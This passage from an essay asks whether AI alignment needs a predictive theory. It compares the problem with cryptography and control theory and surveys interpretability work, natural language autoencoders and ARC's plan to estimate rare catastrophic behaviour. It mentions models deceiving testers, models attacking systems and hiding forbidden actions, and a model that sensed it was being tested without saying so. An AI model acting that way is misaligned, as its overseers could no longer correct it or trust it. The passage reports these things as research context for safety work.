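| Criticality | No | Yes, once k passes 1 | The threshold and the rate of growth |
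| Cryptography | Yes | No | A definition of a break and a reduction to a hard problem |
| Control of unstable aircraft | No | Yes | Limits on delay and on what any controller can do |

Cryptography is a good analogy for the failure that Yudkowsky fears most, in which an AI deceives the people testing it. Cryptographers and AI developers both have to define success before they can prove anything about it. But ciphers are small and people design them from scratch, while AI developers train a neural network and then try to find out what it learned. Cryptographers can also show that a successful attack would require solving a problem they believe is hard. AI developers have no established way to show that an AI would have to solve such a problem to deceive them.

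The history of cryptography also supports the theory-first view only in part. Cryptographers found many of their definitions after years of designing ciphers and watching attackers break them, and the cryptographers could survive those breaks.

Control theory fits better if AIs drift away from what people intend faster than people can correct them. Engineers can measure how fast an aircraft's instability grows and calculate whether a controller can cope. Even ordinary software has few tools like this, according to Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, in *What does it mean to understand what we built?* (2026). He writes that software engineering has not yet developed its equivalents of Bode plots or the Nyquist stability criterion, which are standard ways to judge whether a feedback system will stay stable. He thinks software engineers spend too much effort on lines of code and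 too little on behaviour that emerges only when a whole system runs.

Of the four fields, orbital mechanics is the least similar to AI, because it has neither an opponent nor errors that amplify themselves. The rocket is still a good example of how intuition can mislead people about direction, but it is a poor guide to what a theory of AI would look like, because gravity does not react to being studied.

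### Where the search for a theory stands

MIRI, which had argued for developing a theory first, has largely stopped looking for one. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Later that year it parted ways with its agent foundations team, some of whose members continued their work elsewhere. MIRI now argues for an international halt to advanced AI development. This counts against the practical part of premise 4, that researchers can find the theory before anyone needs it. It is weaker evidence that no theory exists, since only a small group had been looking.

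Researchers who study real networks have lowered their ambitions too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) announced that a Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. It had long aimed to break models into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

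Lindsey gives reasons for the change besides difficulty. Anthropic needs to investigate why its models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models also do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people learn less by reading their reasoning.

Translating a model's internal activity into words has gone better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model's internal activity reflected a belief that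 it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

The training rewards recovering the numbers accurately but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools resemble Fermi's neutron counters, but their users lack a theory like the one Fermi used to judge which readings were worrying.

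Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of numerical settings. Researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. For example, a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer made sense. Cammarata blames design flaws and weak tools. When the model is given ordinary design improvements but keeps the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

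Winer points out that deception, like all thinking, arises from how a network's parts interact, so someone who understood each neuron on its own could find every one harmless and still miss the deception.

ARC's plan comes closest to what Fermi's team had, a way to calculate a danger before it appeared. If a model behaves catastrophically once in a billion uses, a million tests have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including even one case. Winer and his colleagues want to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior from the network's internal settings, then train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

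A single ReLU shows the idea. If its input x follows the standard bell curve, its average output is

1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399

Estimating this by feeding in random inputs would take about 340,000 of them to get a typical error of 0.001, while the formula needs none. The centre has an algorithm that does something similar for simple layered networks with random settings, and on average it beats sampling.

Real models are much harder because training gives them structure that random networks lack. ARC still has to detect that structure as it forms, extend its estimates to the networks that companies use, and handle the inputs that people type instead of inputs drawn from a bell curve. It also needs a scoring function to define what to align the model to. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for the kind of estimate it wants.
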